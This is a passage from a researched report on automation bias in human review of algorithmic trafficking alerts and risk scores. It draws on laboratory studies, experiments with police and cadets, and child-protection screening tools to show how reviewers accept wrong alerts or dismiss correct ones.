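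In *Using AI to Fight Trafficking Is Dangerous*, Human Rights Watch objects to the assumptions behind the alerts. It was responding to a US State Department report that encouraged technology companies to use algorithms to detect trafficking patterns. The organisation fears that language models will repeat the stereotypes in existing guidance. For example, a Homeland Security campaign teaches hotel staff to watch for guests who ask for extra towels or who wait at a bar for someone to collect them. Sex workers may do both for hygiene and safety.

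At least one model has learned a crude stereotype. A 2016 model trained on sex advertisements treated the word "Asian" as a sign of trafficking, Anjali Mazumder of the Alan Turing Institute told The Fuller Project. This example concerns the model's training, however, and Human Rights Watch does not count people whom reviewers wrongly passed on to police.

Brown (2024) interviewed 21 sex workers, academics and members of sex workers' rights organisations for *Policing sex work online*, a thesis at a Canadian university. She asked about signs of trafficking that computer scientists have proposed, including several names in one advertisement, changes of contact details, repeated posting and payment in cryptocurrency. Participants discussed other plausible reasons for such behaviour, which a reviewer might not consider. They also feared that software that looks for these signs would continue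 a history of anti-trafficking measures that harm sex workers, particularly those who are racialised, migrant or transgender.

Brown's participants judged how proposed models might affect people, so their answers cannot show how often a working tool causes harm. Her sample included people with strong reasons to distrust the police, just as the Santa Clara panel included a company with a product to sell. The innocent explanations are useful whatever the speaker's motives, because a developer or police force can check them against real cases.

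Some organisations use advertisement data to offer help rather than to investigate, by sending unsolicited text messages to advertisers' phone numbers. A Canadian project described in *Text messaging for human trafficking outreach* chose texts partly because advertisements in a city like Edmonton typically contain several hundred phone numbers, too many for a small organisation to call. For an independent sex worker, a text seems much less harmful than a police visit. An organisation that texts every number also doesn't need to decide beforehand who is a victim.

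The results of sending unsolicited texts to possible victims may be much worse than this reasoning suggests. Bhalerao, McDonald and colleagues studied the practice in North America in *Ethics and Efficacy of Unsolicited Anti-Trafficking SMS Outreach*. Human Rights Watch quotes their conclusion that such approaches are "ineffective" and "exacerbate harm", and their finding that developers, the organisations using the technology and sex workers were at odds. One participant in the study by Moyo and colleagues warned that a trafficker who saw a hotline advertisement on a victim's phone might respond with violence. An unexpected text offering help could carry the same risk, so an organisation cannot assume that even this mild response to a flag is safe.

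Police paperwork may offer firmer evidence than interviews. ESPLERP's *How The War On Sex Work Is Stripping Your Privacy Rights* (2025), a report by a sex workers' rights group, draws on police cases, invoices, purchase orders and training materials. Invoices can show which tools a department bought, and case files may record how officers found someone. But an alert that a reviewer rejects rarely produces a case, so case files alone would omit most rejected alerts.

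### More reports than police can read

Human review also fails if nobody has time to do it. A 2024 Stanford report examined the CyberTipline, the US system through which online platforms report suspected child sexual abuse material. As quoted by Human Rights Watch, the report found that platforms are "incentivized to overreport", which left police "overwhelmed by the high volume" and unable to identify perpetrators. This differs from automation bias because the reviewers may not trust the reports at all, and a serious case may wait among thousands of weak ones.

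Most CyberTipline reports do not concern trafficking, so the size of its backlog is weak evidence about trafficking alerts. But banks could have a similar incentive to over-report, because police do the extra work when a bank reports too many customers, and the bank may face action from its regulator if it misses a trafficker. If police skim the reports to keep up, sending more of them could reduce the number of victims found.

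A simple indicator can flag thousands of advertisements on a single website. Sky News applied indicators from STIM, the British police checklist, to escort advertisements over several months. On Vivastreet, more than 7,000 advertisements, over half of the total, had phone numbers that appeared more than once. On AdultWork, another site, 357 listings had the same wording. The sites' operators replied that duplication can be legitimate, for example when touring sex workers use aliases.

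If police treated each of the 7,000 Vivastreet advertisements as an alert and spent ten minutes on it, the work would take about 1,170 hours, or roughly 30 weeks for one full-time officer. Many of the advertisements would have changed before the officer reached them. Grouping them by phone number would cut the work considerably, but the officer would then depend on the software to group them correctly.

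### Scores for children in Bristol

Evidence about a tool is not enough to judge the people who used it. In Bristol, the authorities later concluded that the tool that produced exploitation scores was "not fit" for use, but that does not show what social workers had done with the scores. A faulty model would have done little damage if they had mostly ignored its scores. But if social workers used them to decide which children to support first, an exploited child with a low score could have waited longer for help.

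A researcher could study how scores affect social workers' decisions by comparing decisions about children with similar files but different scores. The researcher would also need to know what later happened to the children, including those whom nobody identified as exploited at the time. Records of who opened a score, and when, would show whether a worker had seen it before deciding. Some developers whom Moyo and colleagues interviewed had built such audit trails into their tools to detect misuse, such as a user stalking a former partner. The same records could help measure how much attention reviewers give each alert.

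### Why similar decisions are easier to study

Researchers cannot easily measure how people respond to wrong alerts in live trafficking work. They often do not know which alerts are wrong, and they cannot plant false ones among real cases because police might act against an innocent person. In an experiment, researchers write the cases and know the correct answers, so they can give some participants a wrong recommendation and compare their decisions with those of participants who receive none. But participants' decisions cannot lead to anyone's arrest or continued exploitation, so they may be less careful than they would be at work.

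Child-protection agencies provide evidence from real decisions. Where staff see a risk score before deciding whether to follow up on a report of suspected maltreatment, the agency can record both the score and the decision, and researchers can study cases in which the two differ. But the rate at which these staff override scores cannot be used to estimate how often bank analysts catch false trafficking alerts. Child-protection staff usually start with a report that somebody has made about a particular child, while a bank analyst may start with a customer nobody has complained about, so a far larger share of the analyst's alerts may be wrong.

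## Laboratory research on automation bias

Research on automation bias began with aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. Computers had taken over jobs such as detecting faults and calculating fuel-efficient routes. Psychologists suspected that flight crews would make new kinds of mistakes by relying on the computers, and tested this with simulated flights.

### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people who did the same simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty undergraduates, each alone at a screen, used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and following their position on a map. They had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point,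 which happened 100 times over eight flights of a little more than eight minutes each.

Half the students also had a monitoring aid, a panel that announced these events and recommended what to do. It was right on 88 of the 100 events. It showed nothing on six others, so a student who relied on it would make an omission error. On the last six, it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, so a student who followed it would make a commission error. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that their other instruments were always accurate. All of them remembered afterwards that the instruments were accurate, so anyone who checked the gauges and the map had the right answer.

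The table gives the average number of correct responses.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka does not report the figure of 6.0, which is what remains after subtracting the other averages from that group's total.

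Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. (Skitka gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65% in the text, but her own average implies 59%.) Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap between the groups "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, by five events in 100, because the aid was usually right. Goddard, in a thesis on automation bias in medicine, warns that averages can hide the bias in this way. A bank that measured only its analysts' overall accuracy could conclude that new software had helped them without noticing that they had stopped catching its mistakes.

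The value of such an aid depends on how often it fails. In this experiment, the aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it was right and reduced them by about 0.52 when it was wrong or silent. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, they would have done better without it once it failed on more than about a fifth of events. This threshold is rough, since people would probably rely less on an aid that failed so often.

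The students followed the aid even though they underrated it. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but the students guessed about 81% and 82%. Warning reviewers that software makes mistakes may do little good, because these students already believed that the aid made more mistakes than it did.

### Why people follow a wrong instruction

Psychologists offer several overlapping explanations. The simplest is that people save effort, since pressing the recommended button takes almost no attention compared with reading a gauge. Experiments on simulated prescribing measured this directly. Participants with computer advice were less likely to open the drug references they needed to check it, and those who spent less time on the references made more mistakes.

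People may also treat the computer as an authority that knows better than they do. Skitka's questionnaire gives some support for this. Students who believed the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Those who thought it often gave wrong instructions followed fewer of them (−0.44).

A third explanation is shared responsibility. People tend to try less hard in a group than alone, and they may treat a computer as another member of the group. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when spotting brief flashes on a screen. In her own study, commission errors correlated most strongly (0.66) with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. But the students reported this feeling after the flights,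 and some may have been describing what they had just done, so the correlation does not establish what caused the errors.

If the explanation is right, trafficking alerts are a hard case because so many people share responsibility for them. A bank analyst may forward a doubtful alert assuming that police will check it, and the officer who receives it may assume that the bank already has.

The last explanation is divided attention. It links automation bias to complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little because it seems reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They proposed that attention is central to automation bias too. The two ideas overlap, but Goddard's thesis distinguishes complacency, a way of dividing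 attention among several tasks, from automation bias, which can occur when someone has only one decision to make and actively favours the computer's answer.

Divided attention alone does not explain Skitka's results very well. If the students had relied on the aid to free their attention for flying, they should have done better with the joystick, but they did not. They also found the session just as difficult as the students without the aid did.

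Someone can make a commission error because they never looked at the contradictory evidence, looked at it but gave it too little weight, or looked at it without taking it in. These causes call for different remedies. Software that makes an analyst open a customer's full record before forwarding an alert addresses only the first.

Wrong advice may also be more dangerous than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined the first failure of an aid that had worked many times. A wrong recommendation reduced accuracy much more than a missing one. The students in Skitka's study likewise followed wrong instructions more often than they missed events the aid did not announce.

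### Workload, difficulty and experience

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies, selected from 13,821 papers, across several fields with a focus on healthcare. Heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure all appeared to increase reliance on the machine. People relied on it less when they were experienced or confident in their own judgement, and more when they were inclined to trust automation.

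In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that automation bias also occurred when people had a single task, typically diagnosis, and the machine's output was hard to check. Most early experiments had given people several tasks at once, so the bias could have been a problem only for people who were overloaded. Lyell and Coiera concluded that it depends on the mental effort a decision demands, which may be high even when a person has nothing else to do.

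This finding is probably the most useful one for trafficking alerts. It suggests that reviewers will rely more on the software when they assess a risk score than when they check a face match, although a wrong score is harder to detect than a wrong match.

However, the evidence on task difficulty is inconsistent. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested medical students with a simulated prescribing system. They made some cases more complex and interrupted participants during others. Wrong computer advice increased omission errors by 24.5% to 33.3%, depending on the type of case, and participants made commission errors 52% to 66% of the time. Complexity and interruptions did not affect automation bias. All of the cases may have demanded enough effort to tempt people into relying on the advice, or difficulty may matter less than the reviews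 suggest.

Experience reduces automation bias, but not enough to make experts a dependable safeguard. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

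Experience with the software may have the opposite effect from experience of the work. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, cites evidence that clinicians who grow used to a system can start to doubt their own instincts and accept the system's mistakes. A detective who has interviewed trafficking victims for 20 years could respond quite differently to a wrong alert than an analyst who has used the same alert screen for five.

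A more recent review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), covers 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. Romeo and Conti found that explanations often made a system more acceptable to people without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff. ThetaRay's bank software sends analysts an explanation with every alert, but this evidence suggests the explanations may not help analysts spot wrong alerts.

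Automation bias also occurs with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a state-of-the-art model gave them wrong advice. Fluent, confident text might make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

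Much of the older evidence also has a weakness. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant compared with a control group working without the machine, so people might have made some of the same mistakes alone.

### Rare targets and false alarms

In Skitka's experiment, only six of the 94 instructions on the screen were wrong. By contrast, if trafficking is rare, even a fairly good tool could be wrong in 86% of its trafficking alerts. Two other well-known effects then become important, and both make people dismiss real cases.

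People tend to miss rare targets. A baggage screener who almost never sees a weapon is more likely to overlook one than a screener who finds them often. Most searches turn up nothing, so the screener stops looking sooner and wants stronger evidence before calling for a second look.

People also respond more slowly to an alarm that is usually wrong, or stop responding to it. Romeo and Conti describe reliability as the strongest influence on trust in a system and note that failures, particularly the first, can badly damage that trust. Ignoring a worthless alarm is sensible, but reviewers show algorithm aversion when they stop checking an alarm that is right often enough to deserve a check.

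A simple model from signal detection theory, the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty, shows how strong the pressure to dismiss alerts can be. Suppose each alert gives a reviewer an overall impression of how suspicious the case is, and she forwards every case above some cut-off. Correct alerts look more suspicious on average than false ones, but the two groups overlap. This hypothetical reviewer can judge 84% of cases correctly when half of all alerts are right. (Her impressions of correct and false alerts form two bell curves with averages two standard deviations apart.) The table shows her best cut-off in three situations, each with 1,000 alerts.

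| Correct alerts | What the reviewer tries to do | Correct alerts dismissed | Wrong alerts forwarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | Make as few mistakes as possible | 79 (16%) | 79 (16%) |
| 140 | Make as few mistakes as possible | 65 (46%) | 24 (3%) |
| 140 | Avoid dismissing a victim, which she counts as ten times as bad as forwarding a wrong alert | 15 (11%) | 193 (22%) |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. When correct alerts become rare, she dismisses nearly half of them, even though she is never tired, bored or careless. If she cares much more about not missing victims, she dismisses few correct alerts but forwards 193 wrong ones along with 125 correct ones. A trafficking unit could therefore make either mistake with the same staff and software, depending partly on which error its managers punish.

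Units are more likely to accept wrong alerts when the software has usually been right, when its output is hard to check, and when someone else will review the case later. A bank that fears its regulator also has a reason to forward doubtful alerts. Units are more likely to dismiss correct alerts when most alerts lead nowhere and every forwarded case uses scarce police time. The same office might make both mistakes, for example by trusting face matches too much while ignoring keyword flags from jail calls.

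Time pressure could make analysts either more or less likely to accept an alert. The reviews link it to greater reliance on the machine, but in many of the experiments, agreeing with the machine was also the quickest option. If an analyst can dismiss an alert with one click but has to write a report to forward it, time pressure may lead to more dismissals.

Cases that the software never flags pose a different problem. In the earlier example of 10,000 advertisements, the tool left 40 trafficking advertisements among the 8,860 it did not flag. An officer who checked those 8,860 by hand would find one genuine case in about 220, even if she overlooked none. She might reasonably decide that this was a poor use of her time, and the unit would then miss those cases too.

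### What the laboratory leaves out

Most participants in these experiments were students, pilots or clinicians, and most tasks had a right answer that somebody could check quickly. Skitka's students had gauges that they knew to be accurate. In a newer experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had extracted from companies' emissions reports. They accepted each figure or flagged it as incorrect, much as a reviewer does with an alert, but they could also see the original table. A bank analyst has no comparable record of whether a customer is a trafficker. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is hard to prove outside the laboratory because nobody can establish the right answer to many official decisions.

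The percentages from these experiments are poor estimates for trafficking work. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions from an aid that was nearly always right, on a task where they could have seen each mistake at a glance. Reviewers who see mostly false alerts may trust the software much less than the students did, but they will also find it harder to show when it is wrong.

Higher stakes may make officers more careful than students, but not necessarily more accurate. Officers could act on weak evidence because they fear leaving someone with a trafficker.

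## Experiments with police officers and other officials

A few experiments have tested people such as police officers, civil servants, bankers and military cadets, whose work is closer to reviewing trafficking alerts than that of Skitka's students. Most used vignettes, short written cases in which the researcher controls what the machine recommends. These participants showed less automation bias than the students. However, some experiments found signs of selective adherence, meaning that people accepted advice more readily when it fitted what they already believed.

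### Dutch officers and predicted escape routes

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just like I thought* (2023), tested 124 Dutch police officers online. Each officer read up to three cases: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case, the officer had to help close off the area by going to one of two locations. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended a location.

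In each case, one location fitted officers' usual expectations and the other did not. For example, officers had said in interviews before the experiment that cash-machine robbers almost always escape by motorway in fast cars, so the location near the motorway fitted their expectations. The researchers randomly varied which location the system recommended and whether it gave a one-sentence reason, such as that robbery suspects often flee by motorway.

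Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 (none) to 7 (complete). The table gives the average ratings across 294 completed cases.

| Recommendation | No explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicted with officers' usual judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matched officers' usual judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted matching advice 0.38 points more than conflicting advice (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Trust was 0.13 points higher with explanations, a difference that chance could easily produce. The interval for this difference runs from a small reduction to an increase of 0.40 points, so the experiment does not rule out an effect as large as that of matching advice.

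Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not blindly trust AI and that they follow advice confirming what they already thought. The evidence for the second claim is indirect. The main analysis found that officers trusted matching advice more, and that officers who trusted a recommendation more were likelier to follow it, but it did not compare how often they followed matching and conflicting advice. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of choosing the recommended location. By that estimate, the 0.38-point gap in trust between matching and conflicting advice would raise the share of officers who follow the advice from, say, 50% to only about 52%. The total difference could be much larger, since an officer who already favours the motorway will go there whatever the system recommends.

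The experiment also cannot show whether officers catch a machine's mistakes. Neither location was defined as the right answer, so an officer who rejected conflicting advice may have been correcting an error or ignoring a good prediction. The researchers' analysis excluded a group that received no recommendation, so the published results do not show how many officers the advice swayed. Even conflicting advice scored above the midpoint of the trust scale, which suggests that many officers took it seriously.

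The groups also differed in their general trust in technology. Officers who received matching advice without an explanation scored a little under 0.6 points higher than those who received conflicting advice without one, about the same as the difference in their trust in the advice. The researchers think the advice itself may have caused this gap and doubt that the gap substantially affected their findings.

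### Whether explanations help

A common proposal for improving human review is to have the software explain why it flagged a case, so that the reviewer can spot a bad reason. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) tested longer explanations than Selten's team had used. They recruited 12 retired Dutch officers, partly because serving officers were hesitant to take part during discussions of the EU's new AI law.

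In each of eight rounds, an officer read fictional investigation notes and chose where to send a patrol. The officer then saw an AI assistant's choice and made a final decision. Each round had a three-minute limit. Depending on the group, the assistant gave no explanation, a written one, a visual one or a combination of the two. The explanations covered things like past crime, the weather and the assistant's confidence in its prediction.

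Officers who saw the combined explanation reported more trust in the assistant, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the others, but they did not make better decisions. With 12 people divided among four versions, one or two unusually trusting officers could account for the difference in trust, and the researchers report no significance test for it.

The officers chose correctly in about four of the eight rounds on average. The researchers had arranged for the assistant to be right in four rounds and the investigation notes in five, so an officer who followed the notes every time would have scored above the average. The researchers had assigned the "correct" locations themselves, so these scores are a poor measure of the officers' skill at policing.

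The same experiment, run with 180 members of the public, gives firmer evidence on the effects of explanations. Participants chose correctly in about three rounds, and the type of explanation made no detectable difference to their trust or to how well they judged when to rely on the assistant. However, they rated the visual and combined explanations as more useful than no explanation. A software company could therefore get good feedback from customers on its explanations even if reviewers were still accepting the same wrong alerts.

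Twelve participants said they followed the assistant when an explanation was hard to understand, because checking whether it was right took too much effort. The same could happen when a bank's software lists the risk factors behind an alert and the analyst has dozens more alerts to read.

A reviewer will also find no reason to doubt an alert if the explanation cites a sign she already believes in, such as "new in town". An explanation might help more if it pointed to a fact she could check, such as a phone number that appears in another named advertisement. Neither experiment tested this, because participants had no outside records to consult.

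### Stereotypes and biased recommendations

Officers in Selten's experiment used their professional judgment about escape routes, where experience may well be a good guide. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) studied ethnic stereotypes, a more troubling kind of prior belief, in three experiments in the Netherlands.

In the first experiment, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. This test is narrower than Skitka's because it measures whether people defer to a machine more than to a person. People who wrongly followed both equally would show no bias.

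The second experiment repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, was no stronger for algorithms than for human experts. If police reviewers behaved the same way, replacing an officer's tip with a software alert would neither create nor remove this bias.

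The third experiment, with civil servants, again found no sign of automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the timing may explain this. The experiment followed a scandal over childcare benefits in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, so officials may have been unusually alert to discrimination. They may also have recognised what the experiment was about and answered more carefully than they would at work, or civil servants may be less prone to this bias than other people. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, so the evidence that officials follow machines selectively along ethnic lines is weaker than the evidence that the general public does.

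A larger experiment tested whether professionals filter out discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one.

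The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. This suggests that improving the software can help even when reviewers cannot tell good advice from bad. The effect may be modest, because the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice, according to an earlier account from the EU Policy Lab (2024). Reviewers who ignore a discriminatory recommendation avoid copying its bias, but their decisions may still reflect their own biases.

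Discrimination is also hard to spot in a single case. A lender who sees one rejected application cannot tell whether the system rejects similar women more often than similar men. Likewise, an officer who sees one alert about an Asian woman cannot easily tell whether the software treats "Asian" as a sign of trafficking. Somebody has to compare many alerts to detect the pattern, and an individual reviewer may never see enough of them.

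### Cadets at West Point

Military cadets, though not police officers, are training for a profession in which they may have to judge a machine's advice under pressure. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They gave a first answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier images, where they could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice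 and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

Both rates are far below the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed. This may be largely because the cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the students could see the computer's instruction before they acted. The students' aid was also nearly always right, while the cadets' advice was right only about half the time. A bank analyst who sees the software's interpretation on first opening an alert is in a position more like the students'.

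The academy's training may have made the cadets more careful, since it includes courses on working with AI. But the cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice. The civilians identified 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

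Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because the advice was right in only about half of the trials, so participants would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes trials in which participants' first answer was already correct and they kept it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

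The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the source as thoroughly tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-judged trust, and paying attention to testing is sensible if the claims are true. In this experiment, however, the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. A police unit could make a similar mistake by relying on assurances that a supplier's alerts were well tested.

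### How a score changes what people do about risk

The experiments described so far mostly concern whether people accept a recommendation, but many trafficking tools give a score and leave the decision to the reviewer. Green and Chen (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that a score can change both how likely people think a bad outcome is and how much that likelihood matters to their decision.

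The 2,140 participants were members of the public recruited online. Some decided whether to jail defendants before trial, and others decided whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Both decisions require weighing risk against something else, such as a defendant's liberty or a poor family's need for a loan. About half the participants saw a computer's estimate of the risk, without a recommendation.

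Asking the people making decisions to also estimate the risk might have made them worry about it more, so Green and Chen had other participants estimate the risk in the same cases, with or without the score. They used the average estimates to measure how risky each case seemed.

In the loan experiment, the score reduced the average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%. The rejection rate stayed about the same, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, though it should have fallen if people had been as willing to accept risk as before. At a perceived risk of 30%, people who had seen no score rejected about 9% of applicants, while people who had seen one rejected about 19%. The score corrected people's overestimate of the risk but also made them less willing to accept the risk that remained. Green and Chen estimate that this change in attitude raised the rejection rate by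 8.3 percentage points.

For defendants, by contrast, the score made people more lenient with those who seemed low-risk and harsher with those who seemed high-risk. At a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of detention fell by 6.3 percentage points, and at 60% it rose by 8.7. Detention fell overall, but it fell more for white defendants than for Black defendants, which widened the racial gap by 1.9 percentage points.

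Participants who had seen a score became more attentive to risk but gave less support to basing decisions on it. They did not seem to notice the change in themselves, so asking reviewers whether a score influences them may reveal little.

Green and Chen describe a related experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. A risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The experiment did not measure how risky the judges thought each defendant was, so it cannot show whether the score changed their estimates, their priorities or both.

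A trafficking score draws attention to the danger of leaving a victim with a trafficker, but officers get no matching estimate of the chance that a visit will frighten an independent sex worker or expose her to deportation. By analogy with the loan experiment, a score could lower an officer's estimate of the chance that a woman is a victim and still make him more willing to visit her. But Green and Chen found different effects in their two settings and do not know why, so their results don't show how officers would respond to a trafficking score.

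### Short cases and real workloads

A vignette usually gives the participant all the evidence on one screen. Selten's officers could not look up a suspect's earlier arrests, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants could not call the school. These experiments can show how people weigh a recommendation against the evidence in front of them, but they provide little information about whether people would have looked for that evidence themselves. Reviewers of trafficking alerts often need to search other records, and the main effect of automation bias may be that they skip those searches.

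The experiments were also short. The Dutch officers completed at most three cases, the retired officers eight and the cadets ten, so nobody had time to get used to the software, and none of them faced a large backlog of alerts. An officer who doubts a new tool at first may approve its alerts automatically after a year in which it has usually been right. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, and they call for research on repeated use.

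As in the laboratory, nobody suffered from a wrong answer. Selten and colleagues note that officers in the field also work in teams and under time pressure. A colleague's opinion might correct a bad decision or reinforce it.

Participation was voluntary. About 400 Dutch officers received Selten's survey and 124 provided usable answers, and 236 of the 529 cadets invited took part. Volunteers may be more interested in technology, or more conscientious, than those who did not take part.

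### When the officer and the software share a stereotype

These experiments suggest a particular danger for trafficking alerts, although none of them used such alerts. Selective adherence would lead officers to check an alert less carefully when it matches their stereotype of a victim or trafficker. Software trained on police labels or standard indicator lists may have learned the same stereotype. Human review would then be weakest for the people the software is most likely to flag wrongly.

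An invented example shows how the two biases could combine. Suppose a tool screens 2,000 women who work independently, half Romanian and half British, and wrongly flags three times as many of the Romanians. The reviewer expects victims to be Romanian, so he rejects 80% of the wrong alerts about British women but only 50% of those about Romanian women.

| Independent sex workers | Wrong alerts | Rejected by the reviewer | Visited by police |
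| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 Romanian women | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| 1,000 British women | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The software wrongly flags Romanian women three times as often as British women, but after human review Romanian women are 7.5 times as likely to receive an unnecessary visit. A reviewer who rejected 80% of the wrong alerts in both groups would cut the unnecessary visits to Romanian women to 30, which is still three times as many as British women would receive.

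The same habit could harm victims who do not fit the stereotype, such as a British woman whose husband controls her. More accurate software would help her only if the officer believed an alert that contradicted his expectations.

How serious this problem is depends partly on whether an officer's expectations come from personal knowledge of the people involved or from the same indicator lists the developers used. The civil servants' results give some hope that officials can resist acting on ethnic stereotypes, at least when they are alert to discrimination.

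Researchers could test the inference directly with invented case files. They could give officers identical evidence about an advertisement and vary only the woman's stated nationality and whether the software had flagged her. If officers could also open records before deciding, the researchers could see whose records they checked.

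## Field studies of child-protection workers and risk scores

Several child-protection agencies in the United States give staff a computer-generated risk score to help them decide whether to investigate a report of maltreatment. Researchers have compared these scores with the staff's decisions and, in one trial, with children's later hospital records. The staff followed wrong scores far less readily than Skitka's students followed wrong instructions, but the staff had information and time that a reviewer of trafficking alerts may lack.

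### What the workers decide and what the score predicts

Most reports come from people who are legally required to pass on their suspicions, such as teachers, police officers and doctors. Staff either screen a report in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out, which closes it without an investigation. They cannot send someone to every family. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, calculate from Californian records that most first-time confirmed victims had an earlier report that nobody investigated. But needless investigations can be intrusive and traumatic.

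The scores run from 1 to 20 and rank children by the predicted chance that the agency will remove them from home within two years. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, a score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14% and a score of 20 meant 48%. Anyone who read 15 out of 20 as a 75% chance of removal would overestimate the risk about fivefold.

Removal is a proxy for serious maltreatment, which agencies often cannot observe. The two can differ because the agency decides which children to remove, so a model trained on past removals may also learn the agency's past habits. The Colorado model predicted removals fairly well. In pairs of one child the agency later removed and one it did not, the model scored the removed child higher about 76% of the time.

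The model relies mainly on the family's earlier contact with child protection and does not use the new allegation. Workers hear the allegation and can look up nearly all the records behind the score, so they can have good reason to depart from a correctly calculated score. A child with no recorded history may have a low score even when someone makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires workers to investigate. Another child may score 20 because of a long history, although the latest report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

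### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for its hotline staff. The software gave each child two scores, one predicting removal and one predicting a further report to the hotline, and displayed the highest score for any child in the case. If a removal score reached 18, the software marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

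The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some scores, although most displayed scores were correct or close to it. The software's database queries sometimes returned zeros for facts that were in the records, so many of the wrong scores were too low, though some were too high. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could open the records and see the correct facts.

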